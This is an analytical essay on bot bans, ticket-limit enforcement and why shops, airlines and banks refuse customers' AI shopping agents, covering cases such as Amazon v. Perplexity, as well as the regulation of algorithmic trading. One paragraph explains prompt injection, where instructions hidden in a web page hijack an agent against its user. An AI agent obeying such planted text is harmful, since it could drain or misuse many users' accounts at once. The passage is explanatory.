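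A stronger argument was that Ticketmaster knew and didn't mind. In a 2018 slide reproduced in the FTC's complaint, Ticketmaster attributed 3,188 accounts to Key Investment Group and warned of "serious negative economic impact" from an eight-ticket limit across the board. In February 2024, after learning of the FTC's investigation, Key Investment Group wrote to Ticketmaster under a false name, confessed to buying 61 tickets to a Bad Bunny concert with a limit of six, and asked for a cancellation. Ticketmaster's support desk replied that the limit applied per account and that using different accounts and cards was "within the guidelines", which contradicted Ticketmaster's written policy.

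Judge George Russell refused to dismiss the case on 28 April 2026. His *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) for the US District Court for the District of Maryland relies on the words "any person". He added that the harm could come from bots, from the people who write their code, or from individuals who "work in concert to recreate what bots otherwise accomplish". Senator Marsha Blackburn, who drafted the law, and Senator Ben Ray Luján had told the court in a joint brief that they never thought it was confined to bots. Russell did not decide whether Ticketmaster condoned the purchases, which is a question of fact he left for later. He had to assume at this stage that the FTC's allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish that the company broke the law.

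On the same day, Russell let the broker's constitutional challenge to the FTC go forward, as Koenig reported in *FTC Must Face Ticketers' Challenge To Its BOTS Act Case* (2026). The FTC asked him to reconsider that decision in May 2026, the latest step listed in Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC et al*. The FTC had also sued Ticketmaster and its owner, Live Nation, partly under the BOTS Act. In September 2026 a judge ruled that Ticketmaster must face claims that it enabled resellers and profited from them, as Houghton reported in *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules* (2026).

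### Hired people in place of bots

Ticket brokers have actually carried out the substitution test, which usually requires some imagination. In July 2026 the FTC filed another *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026), against Elite Events, a broker in Georgia. It describes hundreds of hired buyers, known as "pullers", many of them in Egypt or the Philippines. A manager told them which concerts to target, and they needed approval before completing a purchase. One puller opened 28 Ticketmaster accounts with 28 email addresses.

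Elite Events advertised that pullers could earn $400 to $600 in a good week of 80 to 120 tickets, or about $5 a ticket. At that rate, the reseller in the example above could hire people to buy all 3,000 tickets for $15,000 and still keep $435,000. Replacing them all with software would add little to the profit. The pullers depended on software to disguise their locations and keep their accounts separate, but a person made each purchase, and that didn't help the fans who missed out.

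In October 2026, the US government sued REPS & Co., a San Diego broker, alleging the same pattern on a much larger scale. The company allegedly bought 18.5 million tickets from 2022 onwards, using workers in the Philippines, thousands of accounts and an internal troubleshooting guide called the "Error Bible" (Giacomazzo, 2026, *Ticket Broker Used 1,300 Accounts to Make $833K Off One Beyoncé Concert*).

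So the "bot ban" prohibits evading limits, whether or not a bot is used, and it would lose most of its effect if it covered only machines. Its weakness is its penalties. The FTC alleged that Elite Events made more than $3.5 million reselling tickets to events where it exceeded the limit. The company's settlement includes a $10.7 million penalty, but the FTC suspended all but $300,000 because the defendants could not pay. In the first BOTS Act cases, against three New York brokers who allegedly did use automated software, the FTC also settled for $3.7 million of a $31 million judgment.

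### Why eBay automates bidding but bans shopping agents

Bidders set the price in an auction, so resellers have no fixed low price to exploit. eBay therefore has no reason to ration auctioned goods per person, and it gives every bidder an automatic bidding program.

In eBay's proxy bidding, a bidder enters the most they are willing to pay, and the system bids for them by just enough to keep them in front. Say Ana enters $80 for a camera and Ben enters $120, and the smallest permitted increase is $1. The system raises the price to $81 with Ben ahead. If nobody else bids, Ben pays $81, and Ana never learns that he was willing to pay $120.

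The winner pays roughly the second-highest maximum, so in theory each bidder should enter their true maximum once, and the timing shouldn't matter. A bidder who enters less risks losing the item at a price they would gladly have paid, and one who enters more risks paying too much.

Alvin Roth and Axel Ockenfels found that bidders timed their bids differently depending on how an auction ended. *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions* (2002) compares eBay, where auctions end at a fixed time, with Amazon's former auctions, which continued until ten minutes had passed without a bid. About 40% of eBay's computer auctions and 59% of its antiques auctions received their last bid in the final five minutes, compared with about 3% of Amazon's auctions in both categories. Experienced bidders were more likely than novices to bid late on eBay and less likely to do so on Amazon,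 which suggests that they had learned what worked under each set of rules.

Late bidding can work because many people bid below their true maximum and go higher when someone outbids them. A bid in the last few seconds leaves them no time to respond. Experts on antiques have another reason to wait, because bidding early would show everyone else that the piece is probably genuine. Waiting is also risky, because a bid sent at the last moment may not arrive.

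Sniping software places a bid seconds before an auction ends. eBay allows last-second bidding and has long tolerated these programs. That seems right under the substitution test, because people also sniped by hand, and their advantage came from the fixed deadline. If eBay wanted to stop sniping, it could extend auctions after late bids, as Amazon did, which would make the software useless without a ban.

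eBay treats AI shopping agents differently from proxy bidding. Its user agreement, as revised in early 2026, bars "buy-for-me agents", bots driven by language models, and any process that tries to place orders without human review, unless eBay has given permission. One difference is how much the person has decided. Ana chose the camera and the $80 limit, and the proxy only carries out her instruction. A shopping agent might choose the camera, judge whether the seller's description is honest and commit the money, and any mistake could lead to a dispute that eBay has to resolve.

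This explains the clause about human review better than it explains the rest of the ban. An agent that asked Ana to approve every purchase would still need eBay's permission. Sniping services also log in automatically, and the new wording seems broad enough to cover them if eBay chose to apply it. In practice, eBay distinguishes automation that it provides or tolerates from automation that it has not approved. That distinction does not depend on equal shares, so the ban has to rest on the kinds of reasons that shops and airlines give for refusing agents.

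### Driving tests: only the learner may book

Britain responded to bots in its driving-test queue by excluding almost every kind of helper, human or not. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into car driving test waiting times* (2025) reports that the average wait for a test was 22 weeks in September 2025. In early 2020 it had been just over five weeks. Some learners reportedly paid third parties up to £500 for a test that normally costs £62 on a weekday. Third parties, often using bots, were booking many of the slots, according to the National Audit Office's *Watchdog urges DVSA to address driving test delay backlog*, but the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) had also failed to recruit enough examiners.

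People could resell driving test appointments, even though only the named learner could take the test, because learners could swap appointments with each other. A swap counted as a change to the booking, and each booking could be changed up to six times.

The DVSA consulted the public on several options and chose to let only learners book. DVSA's *Changes to booking system* (2025) records that 79.6% of learners supported this, but only 31.1% of driving schools did. The rule took effect on 12 May 2026. It is now illegal to book a car driving test for someone else, and learners may not use services that scan the booking system for cancellations. The official guidance, *Changes to driving test booking rules in 2026*, says a friend or relative can help, but the learner must be present. Learners can now change a booking only twice and move it only to a nearby test centre. These rules were still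 in force in late November 2026.

The loss from DVSA's changes to driving test booking falls mainly on people who had done nothing wrong. Driving instructors used to book their pupils' tests around their own diaries, but now they can only mark the hours when they are free. Learners who used an app to find a cancelled slot at a fair price have lost that option too. DVSA accepts in a notice to instructors, *Next steps for changes to the driving test booking service*, that "reasonable professionals disagree".

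The rule also relies on learners confirming online that they are the person taking the test, and an AI agent working in the learner's own browser could tick that box. The guidance does not mention AI agents, though an agent that kept checking for cancellations would presumably count as an unofficial scanning service. The DVSA monitors the booking system and can cancel a booking or make the learner use the telephone. Monitoring might catch a reseller who handles hundreds of bookings but is less likely to catch an agent that makes only one.

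Waits for driving tests had fallen below 20 weeks by October 2026, as Jervis reported in *Driving test wait times finally dip below 20 weeks* (2026). The booking rule deserves little of the credit, because examiners also carried out more tests, about 2.16 million over the preceding year. DVSA's *End of the road for unofficial driving test booking services* (2026) gives a figure of 1.84 million for the year to March 2025. Keeping resellers out can lower what learners pay and allocate slots better, but it adds few tests, if any.

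### Prices, queues, lotteries and names

A seller who wants to defeat resellers can remove the gap between the two prices, or can make it harder for one buyer to collect many people's shares. The choice affects different groups of buyers:

| Remedy | Who gains | Who loses | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market pricing | Performers, and fans who can pay | Fans who can't | Anger at the seller |
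| Lottery | Fans without free time or a fast connection | Devoted fans who would have queued | Multiple entries |
| Named tickets | Fans who go themselves | Anyone whose plans change | Slow entry, and trade in name changes |
| Identity checks at purchase | Fans who keep to the limit | People without documents, or who want privacy | Borrowed or rented identities |

Market pricing reduces resellers' profits. Ticketmaster once auctioned some of the best seats at concerts, and Aditya Bhave and Eric Budish studied the results in *Primary-Market Auctions for Event Tickets* (2017). The auctions roughly doubled performers' revenue from those seats compared with fixed prices and, on average, nearly eliminated the profit from resale. Ticketmaster later abandoned the auctions anyway. On Springsteen's 2023 tour, the price of some seats rose with demand, which may be one reason brokers made so little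 on his tickets. Some seats reached about $5,000, and *Backstreets*, a fan magazine that had followed him for more than forty years, closed in dismay.

The moral case for prices is that tickets go to the people who will give up the most for them, and the money goes to the performer. A queue also makes people give something up, but the hours they spend waiting benefit nobody. The same argument partly supports resale, because it moves tickets to people who want them more. Phillip Leslie and Alan Sorensen estimated in *Resale and Rent-Seeking* (2014) that resale raised the total value audiences got from a sample of major rock concerts by about 5%, though the extra effort and costs of trading used up a third of that gain.

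In an auction, a rich person who mildly wants a ticket can outbid a poor person who badly wants it. Everyone has 24 hours in a day, so a queue comes closer to treating people as equals. In *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), the philosopher Michael Sandel adds that selling a place to the highest bidder can change the nature of the event. Free public theatre is partly a gift from a city to its citizens, and it is less of one if people pay others to queue for their seats. But a student can wait all morning more easily than a nurse on shift, and an online queue that opens at a set time may mainly reward people with fast connections.

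Martin Weitzman's *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective in Getting a Commodity to Those Who Need It Most?* (1977) presents a model in which prices do better when people differ widely in how much they want the good, and equal rations do better when people differ widely in income. Driving tests suit rations fairly well, because most learners need one pass and a high price would mainly sort them by wealth. Concerts are harder, because some people would pay a month's wages to see Taylor Swift and others wouldn't go for free.

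A performer who wants cheap tickets to reach fans would probably do best with a lottery and named tickets. Identity checks at purchase aren't enough, because a real person may hand over an account for $5, as Key Investment Group's flyers show. A name checked at the door is harder to rent out than an account. The Glastonbury festival prints the registered buyer's photograph on each ticket and bans transfers. Buyers who fall ill then need a way to return tickets for resale at the original price. Returned tickets have to go to new buyers at random, or resellers will arrange for their own customers to get them.

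A lottery also removes the advantage of speed, so it no longer matters whether a fan fills in the form or asks an AI agent to do it. The organiser still has to make sure each person enters only once, perhaps with a personhood credential.

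## Shops, airlines and banks that refuse a customer's AI agent

A customer who sends an AI agent to buy batteries from Amazon is unlikely to leave other customers without any. Amazon would welcome the same order if she placed it herself. Its objection is only to the agent, so it needs a different reason from those that support ticket limits.

The owner of a website pays for the servers that run it, and owners may decide how others use their property. But customers may usually get help with things they have a right to do themselves. These claims conflict when a site refuses a customer's agent. Perplexity, an AI search company, relies on the customer's claim, arguing that an agent inherits its user's permissions. Amazon replies that agents must identify themselves and get the site's consent, as Digital Watch explains in *Perplexity's Comet hits Amazon's policy wall*.

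### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, which has an optional assistant that can shop for the user. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes how it works in *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026):

1. The customer tells the assistant what to find or buy on Amazon.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them from the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers.
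3. The servers send back instructions for the next step on the page.
4. The browser on the customer's computer carries out that step and exchanges data with Amazon.

Perplexity's servers therefore direct the shopping without ever contacting Amazon's.

Amazon reportedly asked Perplexity to stop using agents in its shop about a year before suing the company. Perplexity agreed but started again when it released Comet, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Browsers identify themselves to websites with a line of text called a user-agent string. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, notes that Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise and block Comet's assistant.

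Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond its authorisation. It also had to show that Perplexity obtained information through that access and that the access caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

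On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She thought the question was close. In her view, though, the customers' permission could not make up for Amazon's refusal, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*. Her order barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's protected systems and told the company to destroy the data it had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, paused the order eight days later, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

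On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the judges concluded that the customer had accessed Amazon's computers with the assistant's help. They reasoned that Perplexity's servers had not accessed them, because they never communicated with Amazon's directly, and that the assistant could not have done so in the legal sense, because it is "a tool, not a person".

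The judges were also cautious because the CFAA is a criminal law, and courts resolve doubts about criminal laws in the defendant's favour. On Amazon's reading, customers who used the assistant might themselves have been committing a crime. The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. They found it too abstract to argue that the assistant might not choose the best price or product, and Amazon's security concerns did not persuade them. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

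Chesney had decided whose permission counts. The appeals court didn't need to, because it found that Perplexity had not accessed anything. Its ruling therefore does little to resolve the conflict between owners and customers. The ruling depends on which computer sends the requests, so an agent's maker could still be liable if the agent did the same shopping for the same customer from the maker's own servers. The maker might also be liable if the agent acted with less direction from its user.

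Amazon can also try other legal claims. The judges said it could still regulate access through its terms of service, and they did not rule on tort claims, which cover civil wrongs such as trespass. In an earlier case, the data company hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit that collecting public LinkedIn profiles was not unauthorised access under the CFAA, but it then lost on breach of contract. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ, according to Ropes & Gray.

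In comments on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), law professor Eric Goldman raises the problem that if the customer is the one who accesses the site, the most obvious party for Amazon to sue is the customer. He recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster beat RMG, a company that, as he understands it, supplied ticket brokers with buying software and helped disguise their requests. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning might suggest Ticketmaster should have sued only the brokers. Goldman thinks courts may reconcile the two cases by looking closely at how much the software company does for its users, which would make results hard to predict.

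On 18 August Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against rogue agents, according to MLex (2026). The court denied the request on 10 September. Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, as Constantin reported in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The August ruling assumed that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, so evidence that they did could revive the hacking claim.

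### Trespass and the cost of traffic

Before the disputes over AI agents, website owners could sometimes rely on trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone else's movable property. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge*, eBay claimed that a crawler interfered with its servers by collecting auction listings for a rival site. The crawler's share of eBay's traffic was small, but the court also worried about what would happen if other companies did the same.

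The California Supreme Court narrowed the trespass theory in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Hamidi had sent emails to tens of thousands of Intel employees, and Intel lost because he had not damaged its computers or impaired how they worked. An owner who relies on trespass now has to show such harm or a real prospect of it, which would be very hard to do against one customer's agent.

Refusing agents might be easier to justify if many customers used them. Platforms have told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering a single request can generate 20 times as much traffic as a human. If 5% of a shop's customers switched to agents like that, its traffic would nearly double. For every 100 units it had before, it would get 95 from the remaining humans and 100 from the agents.

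This would be a good reason to limit how fast agents can load pages or to charge for heavy use, but not to ban an agent that loads ten pages and buys a kettle. Most of the AI traffic that site owners complain about also comes from sources other than customers' agents. Pattison and colleagues cite an estimate that crawlers collecting training data produced up to 32 times as much traffic in 2025 as agents acting for users.

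### The refusals of autumn 2026

Amazon began blocking Meta's AI agent, Muse, on 20 September 2026, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating the shop's terms. Amazon complained that Meta had not told it Muse would access the site, that Muse did not identify itself, and that it appeared to capture and store customers' login details. It also accused Muse of scraping account data and of showing people products without regard to their shopping history. Meta had said at launch that Muse can use stored passwords and payment details without seeing them.

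Amazon's spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, compared Muse to a food delivery app, which should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". The comparison is partly fair, because Meta offers shopping to the public as a service, and a restaurant can reasonably refuse to appear in a delivery app. But Muse also acts for one customer at a time, like an assistant who phones in an order, and a restaurant has less reason to object to that. Amazon's own Buy for Me feature buys other brands' products on their websites, so Amazon's position is consistent only if it lets those brands refuse.

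Banks gave the most specific security reason. Jeremy Barnum, JPMorgan Chase's chief financial officer, said in October that some agents move money by using shared login details and reading the screen. He called this unsafe and said the bank tries to block it. He warned that customers who share their details could be liable for what the agent does, according to InternetUA's *Обмеження та заборони* ("Restrictions and Bans", 2026). Charles Schwab also cited security when it blocked agents from customer accounts, according to Neely's *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)* (2026).

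Yelp, which publishes reviews of local businesses, admits only agents that pay for its data licensing programme. Neely calls this "a price list, not a principle". Neely also lists Delta among the companies that stop agents from booking, but InternetUA reports only that Delta has no system for such bookings and did not confirm whether it deliberately blocks any particular agent.

Some refusals are accidental. Meta's agent Muse ran into checks at Walmart, a Meta partner, which says it did not design them to stop Muse. Systems built to catch fraud and scraping can't easily detect when an agent is acting for a paying customer.

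United's written policy goes furthest. Its Rule 6.J.6, dated 11 November 2026, prohibits using AI agents to "make, modify or service a Ticket" or to buy anything else from the airline. It applies even if the passenger approves, and it covers AI tools offered through travel agencies. United defines an AI agent broadly, but the rule concerns only bookings and purchases. Rijo reports in *United bans AI agents from buying its tickets, seats and upgrades* (2026) that two travel blogs therefore concluded that an agent may still look up flights and prices.

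United's new rule is on a list of prohibited practices that also includes "hidden-city" ticketing, in which a passenger books a cheaper connecting flight and gets off at the stopover. United says it will cancel without notice a booking made by an AI agent. The contract's general penalties also seem to apply, and they include deleting a passenger's miles, charging a higher fare after the flight and banning the passenger permanently. These penalties are too harsh for asking an assistant to change a seat, especially if the passenger checked and submitted the change.

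### Would the same reason bar a human helper?

Many of these customers could ask a relative or a secretary to do the same task, and airline passengers can use a travel agency. The substitution test is therefore easy to apply to the companies' reasons:

| Reason for refusing the agent | Company | Would it bar a human helper? |
|---|---|---|
| It uses the customer's password | Amazon, JPMorgan, United | Yes, anyone who logs in as the customer |
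| It doesn't identify itself | Amazon | Yes, a relative using the account, but no travel agency that books openly |
| It may buy the wrong thing | Amazon, United | Yes, any careless helper |
| It ignores personalised suggestions | Amazon | Yes, anyone shopping from a list |
| It uses data without paying | Yelp | Only someone who copies a lot of it |

Most of these reasons would also justify barring human helpers. But shops rarely try to stop a husband from using his wife's account, so either they have another reason to refuse agents or software differs from the husband in a way that matters.

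An AI agent poses a different security risk from a human secretary. A fraudster can trick a secretary into sending money, but the next secretary may be more suspicious. An AI agent is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or message and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. A trick that works on one copy of an agent will probably work on the others, so thousands of accounts could be at risk at once. JPMorgan has good reason to worry about this even if it sometimes tolerates a secretary acting for a customer. The risk is much smaller at a shop that sends goods only to the customer's usual address and accepts returns.

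The commercial difference may matter more. View from the Wing, the travel blog that first reported United's rule, said the reason was that chief executive Scott Kirby didn't want "another middleman". Travel agencies are middlemen too, and United still lets their human staff book. But if millions of passengers booked through Muse, Meta could favour one airline over another and charge for doing so. Neely suspects many companies fear losing customer data and part of their profit in this way.

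That is a reasonable worry for an airline, and it would justify bargaining hard with Meta or refusing to pay it commission. It is a much weaker reason to punish a passenger, especially one whose agent runs on her own computer and takes no commission.

### A right to delegate

Pattison and colleagues start from the principle that people entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent. They compare the agent to a relative who makes medical decisions for a patient who can't, and say that a hospital overrides the patient if it refuses to listen to the relative.

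They also draw on agency law, which Noam Kolt, a co-author, has studied in relation to AI. Agency law gives agents duties of loyalty, care and obedience, and determines when they exceed their authority. This helps define what a properly delegated agent may do for its user, but not whether a shop has to deal with it. Even when the agent is human, the other party is generally free to refuse a contract and ask to deal directly with the person the agent represents.

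The medical comparison has a similar weakness. Patients have a right to make decisions about their own bodies whatever the hospital prefers, whereas a customer's right to use Amazon comes largely from Amazon's terms. If those terms forbid AI agents, she has no broader right to pass on to one. The delegation principle therefore can't defeat the owner's claim without some reason why the owner shouldn't be free to set such terms.

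Pattison and colleagues argue that private companies with power over what other people may lawfully do should use the least restrictive means available, a principle they call proportional restriction. A restriction must also do more good than harm, and the company needs evidence of the risk, either from past incidents or from tests that show how the harm would happen. Their remaining principle, transparency, requires agents and websites to disclose information to each other.

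United's rule fails this test as a way of preventing unintended purchases, because requiring the passenger's approval would prevent them too, and the rule applies even when she has given it. JPMorgan does better, because refusing an agent that has the customer's full password seems proportionate until the agent can use something safer. That could be its own login, perhaps with permission to read balances but not to make transfers.

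The principle is most persuasive when a customer can't easily leave. Someone whose salary and mortgage go through one bank has a stronger claim against it than against a shop that sells kettles.

Pattison and colleagues also answer several objections that don't depend on security or server costs.

Lost advertising could matter a great deal to Amazon, since agents don't look at sponsored products. Pattison and colleagues reply that people may lawfully use ad blockers, and that the largest platforms have taken advertising income from publishers by showing the publishers' content elsewhere. The comparison with ad blockers is weaker than they suggest, because a site may turn away visitors who use one. But Amazon still makes a sale when an agent ignores its advertisements, whereas Yelp may get nothing when an agent reads its reviews and leaves, so Yelp's demand for payment is easier to defend.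 Pattison and colleagues themselves expect agents to pay small sums for content, and they would allow restrictions based on real costs.

Some owners justify refusing agents by saying that the site is theirs. Pattison and colleagues point out that the law has long protected screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people, and ad blockers, although both change how visitors use someone else's site. They add that platforms present themselves as neutral meeting places when they want to avoid liability for what users do, so they should also accept the obligations of neutrality. This argument is fair when applied to a marketplace where thousands of businesses sell to the public, but weak against United, which sells mostly its own seats and doesn't claim to be neutral about them.

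The objection with the most support in American law is that companies have no general duty to help their rivals. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court rejected an antitrust claim that Verizon had failed to share its telephone network properly with competitors. Pattison and colleagues accept that this makes a general right of access unlikely under present antitrust law, and want legislators to change it. They see some room for narrower cases. Courts ruled against Bard, for example, for redesigning a biopsy gun only to shut out other firms' needles. Amazon has its own shopping assistants, but it could probably avoid that comparison by saying that blocking Muse protects accounts and advertising income.

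They also suggest that the FTC could act against secret blocking. A company that sells subscriptions while secretly making its customers' agents work less well might be misleading those customers about what they have bought. FTC action could let customers find out about the blocking before paying, though it would not give their agents a right to enter.

### Is an agent just another browser?

Much of the argument depends on how similar an agent is to a browser. Pattison and colleagues argue that a site shouldn't make access depend on which browser a visitor uses, and that an agent is just the tool the visitor has chosen. The Ninth Circuit took a similar view of Comet for the purposes of hacking law. The Knight Institute, which campaigns for free speech and supported Perplexity's appeal, welcomed the ruling partly because journalists and researchers also use automated tools to study platforms.

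An agent is most like a browser or screen reader when the customer makes the decisions. If a person asks an agent to fill in her address, then reads the order and confirms it, the agent works much like a browser with good autofill. For a blind customer, an agent that describes a badly designed page and clicks the button she chooses may be the most practical screen reader available. United's rule appears to bar her from using it to buy a ticket, even if she approves the purchase.

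Comparing an agent to a browser or screen reader works less well when the agent decides what to buy. A browser shows the page that the site sends, and a screen reader puts the same page into another form. Neither compares twenty kettles and picks one. Comet's assistant also depends on instructions from the servers of Perplexity, whose interests may differ from the customer's. If the assistant favoured products whose makers paid Perplexity, the customer might never know.

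An agent can move from one kind of use to the other within a single errand, so a rule based on the type of software will always treat some uses badly. Shops could instead let agents do the searching and have the customer confirm steps where a mistake would be expensive, such as payment. That would also address most of the worry about unintended purchases, provided the customer reads what she is confirming.

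### The AI AGENT Act draft

On 29 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act (AI AGENT Act), a proposed federal law on agent access. Legislators circulate discussion drafts for comment, usually before introducing a bill, and this one was still at that stage when Pattison and colleagues wrote about it in mid-July. They describe it as very close to their own proposals.

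Congress had otherwise paid little attention to AI agents. Pattison and colleagues found them mentioned in a defence law signed in December 2025 and a House spending report of May 2026, and knew of nothing in state legislatures. They think transparency rules have the best chance of becoming law, because sites would have to disclose which agents they block but could still act against fraud.

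## Financial and prediction markets

Stock exchanges have allowed computer programs to trade for decades. Someone who sells 100 shares at $50.02 receives $5,002 whether the buyer is a pension fund's trader or a computer program, and usually never learns which.

A market's main product is a price, which combines what many traders know about how much something is worth. A program that buys shares because a company's accounts look strong moves the price just as a human analyst would. The price becomes more accurate if the program is right, and the program's owner loses money if it's wrong. Better machines can therefore make a market work better, even though they would spoil a chess championship.

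Machine-learning algorithms now account for 60–70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets, according to the European Central Bank's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026). The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, writes in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that professional trading without algorithms is now an exception.

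### The firm behind the machine

Regulators made firms responsible for automated trading. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, adopted *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) partly because some brokers had let customers send orders straight to an exchange without any checks.

A broker must now have controls that reject an order if it would take a customer over a preset credit limit, has a price or size that looks like a mistake, or seems to duplicate another order. Only people and accounts the broker has approved may use its connection to the market. The US rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), puts these controls under the broker's "direct and exclusive control" and requires the chief executive to certify every year that they comply. It also covers orders typed by hand. Its purpose, as the brokers' self-regulator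 FINRA quotes it in *Market Access*, includes protecting "the stability of the financial system".

European law deals with algorithms more directly. Under Article 17 of MiFID II, a firm that trades by algorithm must notify its national regulator and the regulator of the trading venue. The regulators may ask how the firm's strategies work and how it tested them.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) also requires a trading firm to test an algorithm away from its live systems and to have a person chosen by senior management authorise the release. The firm must set limits beforehand on the value and number of orders. It must have a kill switch that can immediately withdraw some or all of its orders, so it must always know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each one. A firm that buys its software remains fully responsible for it.

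ESMA says that these rules still apply when a trader approves each order, if an algorithm chose the price, timing or quantity. United Airlines also disregards human approval, but the passenger loses the ticket, whereas the trading firm only has to test and supervise its software. ESMA's non-binding briefing also suggests retesting when a firm retrains a machine-learning component, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large untested change.

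Two accidents show why the rules concentrate on firms. In August 2012 Knight Capital, a US broker, released faulty software that sent millions of orders in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million, and the SEC later fined it $12 million. In May 2022 a human trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but accidentally created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of it, but the trader overrode a warning about the rest, and an algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. Prices fell sharply, especially in the Nordic countries. ESMA now distinguishes warnings that a trader may override from "hard blocks" that a trader may not. Hard blocks would help against careless people as much as against faulty programs.

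### The flash crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered (FOW, *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*). Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures markets, spent months reconstructing what happened.

At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index, to protect itself against a fall in shares. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. According to the official summary quoted in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), the company's algorithm was set to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the algorithm sold without regard to price or time and finished within 20 minutes.

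High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the first contracts and then began trading them among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The algorithm responded to this volume as if it were real demand. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, it would try to sell 900. If the traders' reselling doubled the volume to 20,000, it would try to sell 1,800, even without new buyers. An automatic five-second pause on the futures exchange stopped the cycle, and prices began to recover.

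The algorithm was one of several causes of the crash. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous, buyers were already scarce, and traders who profit from price differences between markets spread the fall from futures to shares.

A clerk who followed the same instruction, to sell 9% of the last minute's volume at any price, would have done similar damage, though a clerk would probably have stopped and called someone. The fund had previously made a sale of the same size, partly by hand, over more than five hours. So the objection is mainly to an instruction that ignored the price, but machines will carry out such an instruction faster and are less likely to stop.

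The SEC's later rule might not have stopped this sale, because the fund meant to make it and could afford it. The pause did more good, and it applied to everyone.

### Speed races and batch auctions

Most exchanges trade continuously and match orders in the sequence they arrive. Suppose a firm offers shares at $100.01, and then news makes them worth $100.05. The firm tries to cancel its offer while nine equally fast rivals try to buy before it can. The firm's cancellation arrives first only one time in ten, so the firm protects itself by quoting worse prices to everyone, including investors who have never tried to race.

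Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill measured these races in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022). They used about nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange in 2015, including failed attempts to trade or cancel, which ordinary trading records leave out. Each FTSE 100 stock had about one race per minute. The most common race length was 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about a fifth of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of race wins and losses.

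Races to trade first on public news cost investors about 0.005% of the value of all trading, or 50 cents on a $10,000 trade. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill estimate that ending these races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%, and that about $5 billion a year is at stake in share markets worldwide. Investors get very little for this money, since prices would reflect the same news a moment later anyway.

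Banning machines would end these races, but it would also remove the programs that quote prices all day at low cost. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim instead proposed changing the trading rule. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then match them all at the price where the amount people want to buy equals the amount they want to sell.

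If an exchange holds an auction every τ seconds and one trader receives news δ seconds before another, the head start matters only when the first trader receives the news in the last δ seconds before an auction, which has probability δ/τ. With auctions every 100 milliseconds, a lead of a tenth of a millisecond would matter for one piece of news in a thousand. Even then, several fast traders who want the same shares must outbid each other, so most of the gain goes to the seller. A trader who understands a company better than everyone else keeps that advantage, which is desirable in a market.

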